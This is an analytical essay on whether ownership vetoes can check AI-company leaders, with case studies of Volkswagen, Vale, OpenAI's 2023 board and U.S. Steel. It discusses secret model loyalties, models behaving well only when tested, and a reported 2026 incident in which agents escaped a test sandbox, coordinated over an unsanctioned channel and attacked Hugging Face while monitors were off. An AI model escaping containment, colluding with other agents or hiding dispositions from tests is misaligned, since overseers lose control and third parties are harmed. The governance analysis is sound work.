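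Two earlier incidents at xAI did involve deliberate changes. In February 2025 Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed an employee, according to Newsday. In May someone altered the prompt so that Grok gave a particular response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it bypassed its code review, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. If xAI's accounts are right, very few people took part in these changes. Both changes were crude enough for users to notice.

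A slight bias is much harder to notice. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to go easier on their own makers, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of it. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means total favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15. An ordinary user would not detect a difference of that size, and Finke and Casper leave open whether any of the companies intended it.

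### Capability hoarding and the size of the gap

In capability hoarding, the developer keeps improving its models but gives outsiders each one a little later or in a weaker form. This requires neither a secret project nor tampering.

The research group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, if a developer's staff get each model L months before the public does, their best model's time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times that of the best public model.

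| Release lag | Inside lead in task length | Lead if the doubling time is 10 percent longer or shorter | Inside task length if public models manage 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 to 13 times | 272 hours |

The 27-hour figure is METR's highest for a public model. The hours in the last column are less certain than the ratios. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, one plausible error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

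The lead stays constant if the lag does, so a developer that hoards capability has to let the lag grow to increase its lead. Suppose the lag starts at three months and grows by half a month with every release, which increases the lead by about 10 percent each time. After six releases, the lag is six months and the lead has grown from 1.8 times to 3.2 times. After eighteen, the lag is a year and the lead is tenfold, but the company has done nothing on any single day that would work as a trigger.

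A veto is also weak here because it lets its holder stop an act but not demand one. An owner with a veto over every release could delay a model's release further, but could not make the company publish a model that its leaders preferred to withhold.

Many senior employees would know about the release delays, but each delay would come with a reason they could accept, such as more testing or a shortage of chips. The evidence of the delays is a record of when staff and customers first used each model, and outsiders usually have only the customers' dates.

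The formula compares a developer with its own public products. If a competitor sells a model as good as the one the developer is withholding, outsiders can use that model and the lead disappears. Hoarding therefore works only if the developer is ahead of its competitors or they all withhold their best models too.

A tenfold lead in task length also does not make a company's leaders ten times as influential, or even ten times as well equipped. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that models advanced from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both steps are tenfold.

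Models are also weaker at work that depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Political scheming probably depends on judgment at least as much as on programming. But a small improvement can matter a great deal if it lets a model break into a bank's computers when its predecessor could not.

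### When a company withholds a model for safety

Delaying a model can be the responsible choice, and outsiders may struggle to tell a responsible delay from hoarding. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

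Anthropic's reason was plausible and the wait was short. But a company whose leaders wanted a hacking tool for themselves could also announce a dangerous ability, choose a few partners and promise a safer version later. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know how the company's own people used the model in the meantime, and whether anyone had set the conditions for release in advance. The outside partners and the later release both count in Anthropic's favour, but an outsider can't tell from them how people inside the company used the model.

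Release closes only part of the gap, because customers get the version with safeguards while the developer can keep one without them. The lag formula therefore understates the developer's lead in the abilities that the safeguards block.

### One developer, step by step

Suppose a foundation has the same consent list as the OpenAI Foundation over an invented developer, Halden. The company's chief executive wants more power.

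1. In January Halden finishes a new model and gives 400 researchers access. Nothing leaves the company, so the veto does not apply.
2. In February the chief executive asks for an unrestricted version with no logging, supposedly to protect conversations with lawyers. Two engineers set it up. The veto does not apply.
3. From March to May the chief executive uses it to plan a campaign against a proposed safety rule, and to trade shares in firms that the rule would affect. Some of this may be illegal, but the veto does not apply.
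4. Halden had planned to release the public version in April, but it postpones the release twice, citing security, until July. Its release lag grows from three months to six, and its lead in task length from 1.8 to 3.2 times. The veto does not apply.
5. In September the chief executive tells AI agents to give the next model a secret loyalty. Several government departments subscribe to that model over the winter. The veto does not apply.
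6. The following February Halden pays cash for a company that makes drones. The list covers sales of material assets but not purchases, so the veto does not apply.
7. In April the chief executive proposes to merge Halden into another company that the chief executive controls, which would leave Halden's present stockholders with a minority. Assuming the usual definition, this is a deemed liquidation event. The foundation can finally refuse.

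The veto first applies fifteen months after the story begins. If the foundation uses it, the chief executive keeps the trading profits and whatever the campaign achieved, the departments still have the compromised model, and Halden still owns the drone maker. The chief executive already runs Halden and could easily do without the merger, which would leave the foundation with nothing to veto.

A longer list would help a little. If it included large purchases, the foundation could block the drone deal two months earlier. If it included the use of unrestricted models, the veto would apply at the second step, but only if the chief executive asked for consent.

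### Does power have to pass through a transaction eventually?

A defender of vetoes could reply that clever plans and stolen emails don't give a leader lasting power by themselves. The leader also needs money, property, weapons or public office, and somebody usually has to sign something to provide them. This is partly true. Secretly loyal military robots are dangerous only once an army has bought them, and the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe often depend on governments or armies adopting AI.

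Most of these deals, however, would not be on the developer's consent list. An army's order is an ordinary sale for the company that fills it, and the company is not a party to its chief executive's appointment as a minister. Owners wrote these lists mainly to stop a company from giving away its assets or their control over it. A company whose leaders are gathering power may instead be buying assets and winning customers.

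Davidson and colleagues also mention that an AI company could gain power by outgrowing the state, which might involve no violence or illegality, though they make no claim about how likely this is. Suppose a company produces 1 percent of a country's output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. After a little over twelve years, it would produce half of the total. It could do this by reinvesting its profits, without merging with anyone. The veto would weaken as the company grew. Under OpenAI's list, whether assets are material depends on their size relative to the whole group, so a larger company could make larger sales without asking for approval.

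A veto is most useful against leaders whose plan depends on a listed act, such as selling the company or changing its mission. The prospect of refusal might deter them from trying. But leaders who have had better advice than the foundation for a year will also be better at presenting a deal, or at structuring it to stay off the list, which ION managed with ordinary lawyers.

### Are internal leads too small to matter?

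Google DeepMind's report on its own pace gives reason to doubt that insiders have much that outsiders lack. In October 2026 the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

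On November 29, though, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. The two statements could both be true if AI does much of the work but each gain takes more work than the last. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview. Outsiders cannot easily check, because both accounts come from the company.

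Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's outside assessment found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. At a faster pace, the same release lag gives a larger lead. If task length doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a six-month lag would give the tenfold lead that now takes a year.

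In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power must hold AI research back, though he still considers it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later. Readers cannot check much of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

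Competition also limits the lead, as several companies now sell models of similar strength. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold a year, which helps others catch up. They still expected the number of leading developers to shrink, because the best models cost more and more to train and because the first company to automate its research could get far ahead of the others.

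The sceptic has a fair case that capability hoarding gains a developer's leaders little if their lead is small. Private misuse depends much less on the lead, because a target, such as a regulator whose secrets the chief executive wants, probably has no unrestricted model and no reason to expect an attack. A secret loyalty requires enough users who trust the model, but no lead over competitors. DeepMind's 88 percent figure is somewhat reassuring about secret loyalties, because while people still take part in most code changes, a leader who wants to tamper with a model has more colleagues to get past.

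## What happened in companies where an owner could block decisions

Halden is invented, but real owners and boards have held strong formal powers over companies whose managers did something harmful or unwelcome. Such a power can stop an act only if three conditions hold. The power must apply to the act (coverage). The holder must find out about the act in time, with reliable enough evidence (knowledge). The holder must also be able to use the power and make the result last, even if staff, funders or other owners resist (ability to act).

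Lower Saxony at Volkswagen, Brazil at Vale and the US government at U.S. Steel all held ownership rights. OpenAI's board had a stronger power in 2023. It could dismiss the chief executive for almost any reason, so its case shows what can go wrong even when a power is broad enough.

### Volkswagen and the emissions software

The German state of Lower Saxony has about 20 percent of Volkswagen's votes. At most listed German companies, that would be too little to block big structural decisions, which need three quarters of the votes. But a special law, the Volkswagen Act, raises the requirement to more than 80 percent, as Xpert.Digital explains, so Lower Saxony can block these decisions alone. They include spinning off part of the business, according to Euronext.

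According to Volkswagen's *Supervisory Board*, the state also appoints two of the twenty members of the supervisory board, which hires and oversees a German company's executives. Two thirds of the board must approve a new factory or the relocation of an existing one. The ten members who represent the workers can therefore block a relocation by themselves, while the state's two members would need five others to join them.

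Volkswagen's engineers and managers fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road. The company admitted this when it pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017. Fortune (2015) reported that the software was in 11 million cars.

Olaf Lies, the state's economy minister and one of its two members on the supervisory board, said the board heard about the problem only just before the media did, although people in the United States had known for over a year. Stephan Weil, the state's premier and its other board member, said the state's representatives were "completely surprised", according to Fox News. Both men had an obvious interest in saying they hadn't known earlier. More than a year before Volkswagen confessed to US regulators in September 2015, researchers had published a study showing that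 two of its models polluted far more on the road than the rules allowed. The state's board members could have asked about that study, but they might not have learned much, because Volkswagen's staff were giving the regulators false explanations for the results.

The blocking minority made no difference, because installing software doesn't require a shareholder vote. The board seats gave the state some influence, but only afterwards. Rauwald reported that Weil gave the company three months to account fully for the scandal. In 2016 the state's representatives objected when the supervisory board discussed whether to endorse the executives' conduct in 2015. A source close to the state told Reuters that they gave way after a plea from the chairman, because they feared their stand would look like a vote of no confidence (*Management board under fire for bonus scheme*, Canadian HR Reporter).

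At the shareholder meeting that followed, Lower Saxony abstained from the votes on two of the executives, including Martin Winterkorn, who had been chief executive when the scandal broke (IndustryWeek, 2016). The abstention could not change the result because the Porsche and Piëch families' holding company has more than half of the votes.

The state was also close to the company it was supposed to oversee. Weil let Volkswagen's chief lobbyist and lawyers vet a 2015 speech about the fraud, according to DW's *Lower Saxony premier says VW vetted Dieselgate speech* (2017). He partly denied softening his criticism at the company's request. A Volkswagen spokesman told The Star (2017) that such coordination was common practice and that every supervisory board member must respect the company's confidentiality. That duty would have made it harder for a board member who discovered the software to warn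 the public.

### Vale and the Brumadinho dam

Brazil privatised the mining company Vale in 1997 but kept twelve golden shares. Article 7 of Vale's bylaws lets the government veto the company's liquidation and any change to its name, head office, mining purpose or the rights attached to its shares. The government can also veto the sale or closure of any part of Vale's iron-ore mines, railways or ports.

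On January 25, 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine, near the town of Brumadinho. The wet mining waste it had held back buried the company's offices, and the collapse killed 270 people.

The German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable a few months earlier. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates and misleading local governments about its dams. Vale settled the case the next year for $55.9 million. If the accusation was right, Brazilian regulators were being falsely reassured. Vale had no reason to tell the government, as holder of the golden shares, anything about the dam, because it had not proposed any act that the shares allowed the government to veto.

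*Brazil eyes management overhaul for Vale after dam disaster* (VOA) reports that within days of the dam collapse, Brazil's acting president, Hamilton Mourão, said a task force was studying whether the government could or should change Vale's top management. By January 30, a newspaper headline reported Mourão as saying that the government could not intervene in Vale (Brazilian government press digest, 2019). That fits the list of decisions the government could veto, which does not include appointing or removing managers.

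The golden shares could even have worked against safety. If Vale had wanted to close the mine permanently because the dam was dangerous, the government could have refused consent. The shares gave the government no power to make Vale close the mine or repair the dam.

The government also had influence through public-sector pension funds, which held several seats on Vale's board. Mining Weekly's *Brazil govt sets sights on Vale in 'reprivatisation' push* reported that the privatisation secretary, Salim Mattar, called Vale a state company because of these funds' holdings. The board seats had not prevented the collapse either. Two days after the collapse, Vale's board set up two advisory committees with a majority of outside members, according to Vale (2019).

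Public authorities brought about more change than the shareholders did. They revoked a key operating licence at another Vale mine, according to Mining Journal's *We're here to reprivatise Vale*. The mining ministry began to inspect every tailings dam in Brazil and revise the rules for certifying them, its minister said in Engineering News' *Brazil Minister calls Vale 'important' even as prosecutors probe miner*. In early March the chief executive stepped aside after prosecutors recommended his removal. None of these steps needed a golden share, and authorities could have inspected every dam before the collapse without waiting for Vale to propose anything.

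### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A nonprofit governed all of OpenAI's activities in 2023, and its board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him on November 17. In a statement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work.

Former OpenAI directors testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Helen Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern about the release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Tasha McCauley said the nonprofit structure depended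 on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Sam Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra).

Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism reported.

Altman disputed that the directors had fired him for lying and attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he also rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest.

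#### What the directors knew

Much of the directors' evidence came from Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. His sworn account, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, shows that even a board with full legal authority had difficulty investigating its own chief executive. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

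At the request of OpenAI's independent directors, Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

The evidence in the memo was thin in places. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the people involved. One section concerned Altman and the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on it, but he had only heard it second-hand. He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful as a reason to investigate further. He also said the board's process was rushed because the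 board was inexperienced.

A committee of the new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement accurately gave its reasons. It also found that the old board had acted in haste, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

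The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Both sides can cite this finding. The board could still have had a complaint about oversight, because a board needs to trust the chief executive's answers to judge safety or anything else. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the new board that commissioned it had an interest in restoring calm, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two committee members he was asked about.

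#### How the dismissal came undone

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he worried OpenAI's staff would leave en masse and tried to hire both Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, partly to keep them from going to a competitor (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

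OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed the letter himself to save the company. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

One of Altman's conditions for returning was that the old board leave. On November 21, four days after his dismissal, three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned. The directors gave in because they could not keep the company going without the people who wanted him back. Nobody had overruled the board or shown that it lacked the power to dismiss him.

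The directors made avoidable mistakes, so their failure does not show that no board can remove a popular founder. They could have checked the memo, warned Microsoft, and given the staff reasons more specific than a lack of candour. A better-prepared board might have held out. The trial did not settle the dispute over Altman's conduct. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose rather than Altman's dismissal, and the jury rejected them because Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

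### U.S. Steel and the Granite City works

The golden share described earlier gave the government a veto over idling U.S. Steel's Granite City works. In early September 2025, less than three months after Nippon Steel bought the company, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs there and concentrate that work at two other sites (The Japan Times, 2025).

The government easily learned of U. S. Steel's plan to shut its Granite City plant because the company had announced it. *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), published by the steel-industry association AIST, reported that the company had told workers the plant would close in November, although it would keep paying them. In late November, two months after a press release had been enough to alert the government, AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials* (2025) reported the appointments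 of the official who exercises the veto and of the government's director.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told U.S. Steel's chief executive that the administration would not allow the halt. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would supply slabs to Granite City indefinitely. Accounts differ on whether the government formally used the veto. The Wall Street Journal's source said the president was invoking it, while the White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to invoke it, according to Transport Topics (2025).

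The veto probably mattered a good deal because it gave Lutnick a specific legal right to cite, but it was not the only pressure. A local member of Congress credited a hard-fought campaign for the result, and U.S. Steel said it had only wanted to stay flexible. The company might also have argued that a plant with workers on the payroll was not really idle, but it gave way before anyone had to test that argument in court.

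The reversal was also cheap and easy to carry out, because slab shipments hadn't stopped yet and the workers wanted the plant to stay open. Anyone in Granite City could see whether the company was keeping its promise. The episode shows that a veto can work, but it had nothing to do with safety. It also doesn't show whether keeping the plant open was good for the company or its customers.

### Which condition failed

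| Case | Coverage | Knowledge | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Failed: installing software needed no shareholder vote | Failed, by the state's own account | Weak: two of twenty board seats, and the state gave way to the chairman |
| Vale | Failed: the list covered closing a mine, not running it safely | Probably failed: the dam had a certificate of stability | None through the golden shares; regulators and prosecutors could act |
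| OpenAI | Held: the board could dismiss the chief executive | Partial: late and often second-hand | Failed: staff and investors forced a reversal in four days |
| U.S. Steel | Held: idling the plant was on the list | Held: the company announced it | Held: the company reversed its decision |

Extending Lower Saxony's veto to all emissions software would have done little by itself to stop the cheating at Volkswagen. The engineers would have had to describe the cheating to ask for consent, so they would have either lied about the software or not asked. A right to test cars on the road would have helped the state more. Researchers who owned no Volkswagen shares found the high emissions that way.

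At Vale, the government would have needed an inspector whom the company did not choose and could not influence, and the power to order repairs or clear the area below the dam. Even if its veto rights had covered unsafe operation, the government would have had no reason to use them, because the dam had been certified as stable.

With a record of every model release and safety review, OpenAI's directors could have checked the GPT-4 Turbo story in an afternoon. For Sam Altman's dismissal to last, they also needed an interim leader whom the staff would accept and an understanding with Microsoft about what would happen if they fired him. They named Mira Murati interim chief executive, but they had no such understanding with Microsoft, which could hire the rest of the staff.

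No one can estimate a failure rate from these four cases, which were chosen because they are well known and show different things. Three became famous because something went badly wrong. Many successful vetoes leave no public trace because managers who expect a refusal never make the proposal, and undiscovered misconduct leaves no trace either. Even a random sample of four companies with three failures would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 percent for the failure rate.

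### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

None of the four cases involved leaders misusing an AI model. Volkswagen's staff cheated mainly to sell cars, Vale's dam failed because it was not managed safely, and U.S. Steel wanted to rearrange production. The cases are still relevant because they show the problem of an owner relying on managers for information, which is probably worse at an AI developer.

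Steelworks resemble AI developers least, because shutting one down is slow and public. A large data centre is as visible as a steel mill, but an outsider cannot tell by looking what the computers inside are doing. A veto over closing a data centre might therefore work as well as the one over Granite City without helping its holder find out how the company's leaders use the data centre.

A dam is a closer comparison because its weaknesses are hidden inside the structure, outsiders depend on technical certificates, and an inspector who wants more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. But engineers can drill into a dam and measure the water pressure, and they largely agree on which readings are dangerous. Researchers have no equally reliable way to test whether a model has a secret loyalty. A model is also harder to keep track of than a dam, because staff can copy it or delete the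 record of its use.

Volkswagen is the nearest parallel, because its software cut the cars' emissions when it detected a test. A leader could similarly train a model to behave well when it detects a test. Outside researchers uncovered Volkswagen's cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads, which they could do because the company had sold them. Outsiders can test a released model in a similar way, but not one that never leaves the company. Even in a released model, a disposition that appears in one conversation in a million is much harder to find than exhaust that pollutes on every trip.

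OpenAI's case is the most directly relevant because OpenAI is itself an AI developer. The staff's threat to leave worked because the company's value lay mostly in their skills, and in 2023 nobody else could do their work. That may be changing as AI agents take over more of the research. A board might then find it easier to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff supported, because a walkout would do less damage. But the staff would also have less power to resist a chief executive they distrusted, and the board would have to make sure that the agents stopped following the dismissed executive's instructions.

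## How OpenAI's 2025 restructuring produced continuing duties

A veto might restrain a company's leaders between transactions if its holder uses it to bargain. When a company badly wants a deal that needs consent, the holder can make its consent conditional on inspections, reports or limits that continue long after the deal closes. If Halden had once needed its foundation's consent to a merger, the foundation could have asked for a yearly audit of how executives use unrestricted models. This is probably the best argument for a veto as a safeguard against leadership misuse, because the list of actions that need consent does not have to include the misuse itself.

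OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring is the clearest example at an AI developer, although the officials who negotiated with the company held no shares in it.

### What the attorneys general had to trade

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would instead have funded charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had grounds to intervene. California's supervises charitable assets held in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

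An attorney general's power to object is weaker than an ownership veto. A veto holder can refuse for almost any reason, while an attorney general may have to persuade a judge that the plan misuses charitable assets. But the bargaining works in much the same way. OpenAI wanted to raise money, and investors would hesitate to buy into a structure that a court might undo, so the company had strong reason to bargain for a promise not to object.

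Delaware opened its review in October 2024 and hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and in October both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan. In return they obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates and a former OpenAI employee that had campaigned against the original plan.

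The concessions cannot be credited to the attorneys general alone, since OpenAI also faced that campaign and Musk's lawsuit. They also look larger compared with the 2024 proposal than with what the nonprofit had before. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit used to control the management of the whole business and now has a direct say only over safety and security, along with the power to appoint and remove directors. A company that expects to bargain can open with an extreme proposal and then offer, as a concession, part of what the other side already had.

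California also bargained for OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state, which is unrelated to safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta listed it among the results in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) remains in force until both parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, agree in writing to end it. Disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic consequences for a breach. The attorneys general can also use charity law against the nonprofit's directors if they neglect their duties, for example by keeping company directors who undermine the mission.

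Five of the conditions bear on leadership misuse.

| Condition | Does it apply to internal use? | Who can enforce it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt releases | Partly: it oversees development, but the text names only one measure, halting a release | The foundation, through a contract with the company; the attorneys general | No end date; California gets notice of material changes |
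| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Yes, if the use counts as a safety or security issue | The foundation, by removing directors; the attorneys general | If the charter changes, which needs the foundation's approval |
| The foundation receives information, staff and access to models | Yes, though the text does not mention records of use | The foundation, whose board has the last word on resources; the attorneys general | No end date; the support contract ends only with the foundation's written consent |
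| Two directors sit only on the foundation's board | Only through what those directors choose to pursue | The attorneys general | No end date |
| The attorney general gets advance notice of governance changes | No | The attorneys general | No end date |

**The Safety and Security Committee** is part of the foundation's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's board gave it this authority in September 2024 through a resolution that a later board could have rewritten, and the 2025 restructuring made the authority harder to take away.

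The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and its remit includes model development as well as deployment. If that right is read broadly, the committee could order the company to log every use of an unrestricted model. But the memorandum does not define safety and security, and OpenAI has published neither the 2024 resolution nor the contract that sets out the approval right. A chief executive caught using a model to investigate a regulator could argue that this was a legal matter, not a safety or security one. Halting a release would make capability hoarding worse, because it would keep the model from everyone outside the company.

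The committee also acts late in the release process. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the first decision on release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it depends largely on company staff for evidence. It has no release decision to review if the chief executive never proposes a release.

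Under the mission-only rule, the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security matters. The rule is not limited to releases, but it applies only to the reasons behind directors' decisions, and an executive who misuses a model in secret does not bring the matter to them for a decision. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can easily conflict with the mission.

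**Information for the foundation.** Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These rights don't guarantee that he will know more than the directors do, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors often knew too little.

The support contract is potentially stronger. The company must provide staff, research and models to the foundation free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The foundation could try to use this contract to have company engineers check how executives use internal models. The memorandum also requires some regular reporting, even if OpenAI makes no deals. Senior people at the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every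 quarter, members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year, and the company must publish a report on its mission at least annually.

Besides giving the 21 days' notice of changes to control, mission or Class N rights, OpenAI must tell California in advance if it plans to move either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review such a change at the foundation's expense. The attorney general does not learn from these notices or reviews how anyone uses a model.

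The foundation can appoint directors and veto the acts on its consent list only while it holds its Class N stock, and its own board may decide to give that stock up. Giving it up would probably count as a change of control, so the attorneys general would at least have three weeks to react.

### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. If the foundation considered investigating him, most of the people deciding would be his fellow directors at the company.

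OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance and advance the mission and commercial success together. But the shared directors owe the foundation a duty to the mission, while at the company they must also weigh investors' interests, except on safety and security matters. To address this, they are required to take annual training on how the two roles differ.

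The foundation also has financial reasons to be lenient with the company. It held 26 percent of the shares when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this second incentive could bias the safety committee towards speed.

Other stockholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the foundation's 26 percent stake would make removal difficult, because about 90 percent of the remaining votes would have to favour it. This protection weakens as the company issues more shares.

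The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. The public does not know when or why these delays happened, so some may have come before the restructuring. They show that the committee can slow a release, which is much easier to control than private use.

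### How the concessions had fared by September 2026

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 commitments about ten months after the restructuring. It found OpenAI compliant on five: the headquarters, the foundation's formal control, the unchanged mission, publication of the OpenAI Charter and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance on eight more. It found potential breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the resources for the foundation and the requirement that most company directors be independent. It rated compliance as partial on protection for teenagers and uncertain on board committees and conflict-of-interest policies. Two deadlines had not yet passed.

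The coalition opposed the restructuring and could be expected to look for faults, but its grades are fairly cautious. The eight presumed cases matter most to anyone designing a safeguard. They include the committee's contractual approval right and the meetings with the attorneys general, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping these promises.

Much of the coalition's concern came from an incident that July. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and around 700 joined the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed testing three days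 later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

This incident tests whether the conditions work inside the company, although it was not misuse by leadership. The models were unreleased, so the power to halt a release was irrelevant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. If 700 agents could attack another company for a week before OpenAI noticed, a committee of part-time directors has little chance of discovering an executive who asks an engineer to switch off the logging.

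The foundation also seems to lack staff to oversee the company. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and operations, and the coalition found no public sign of oversight staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

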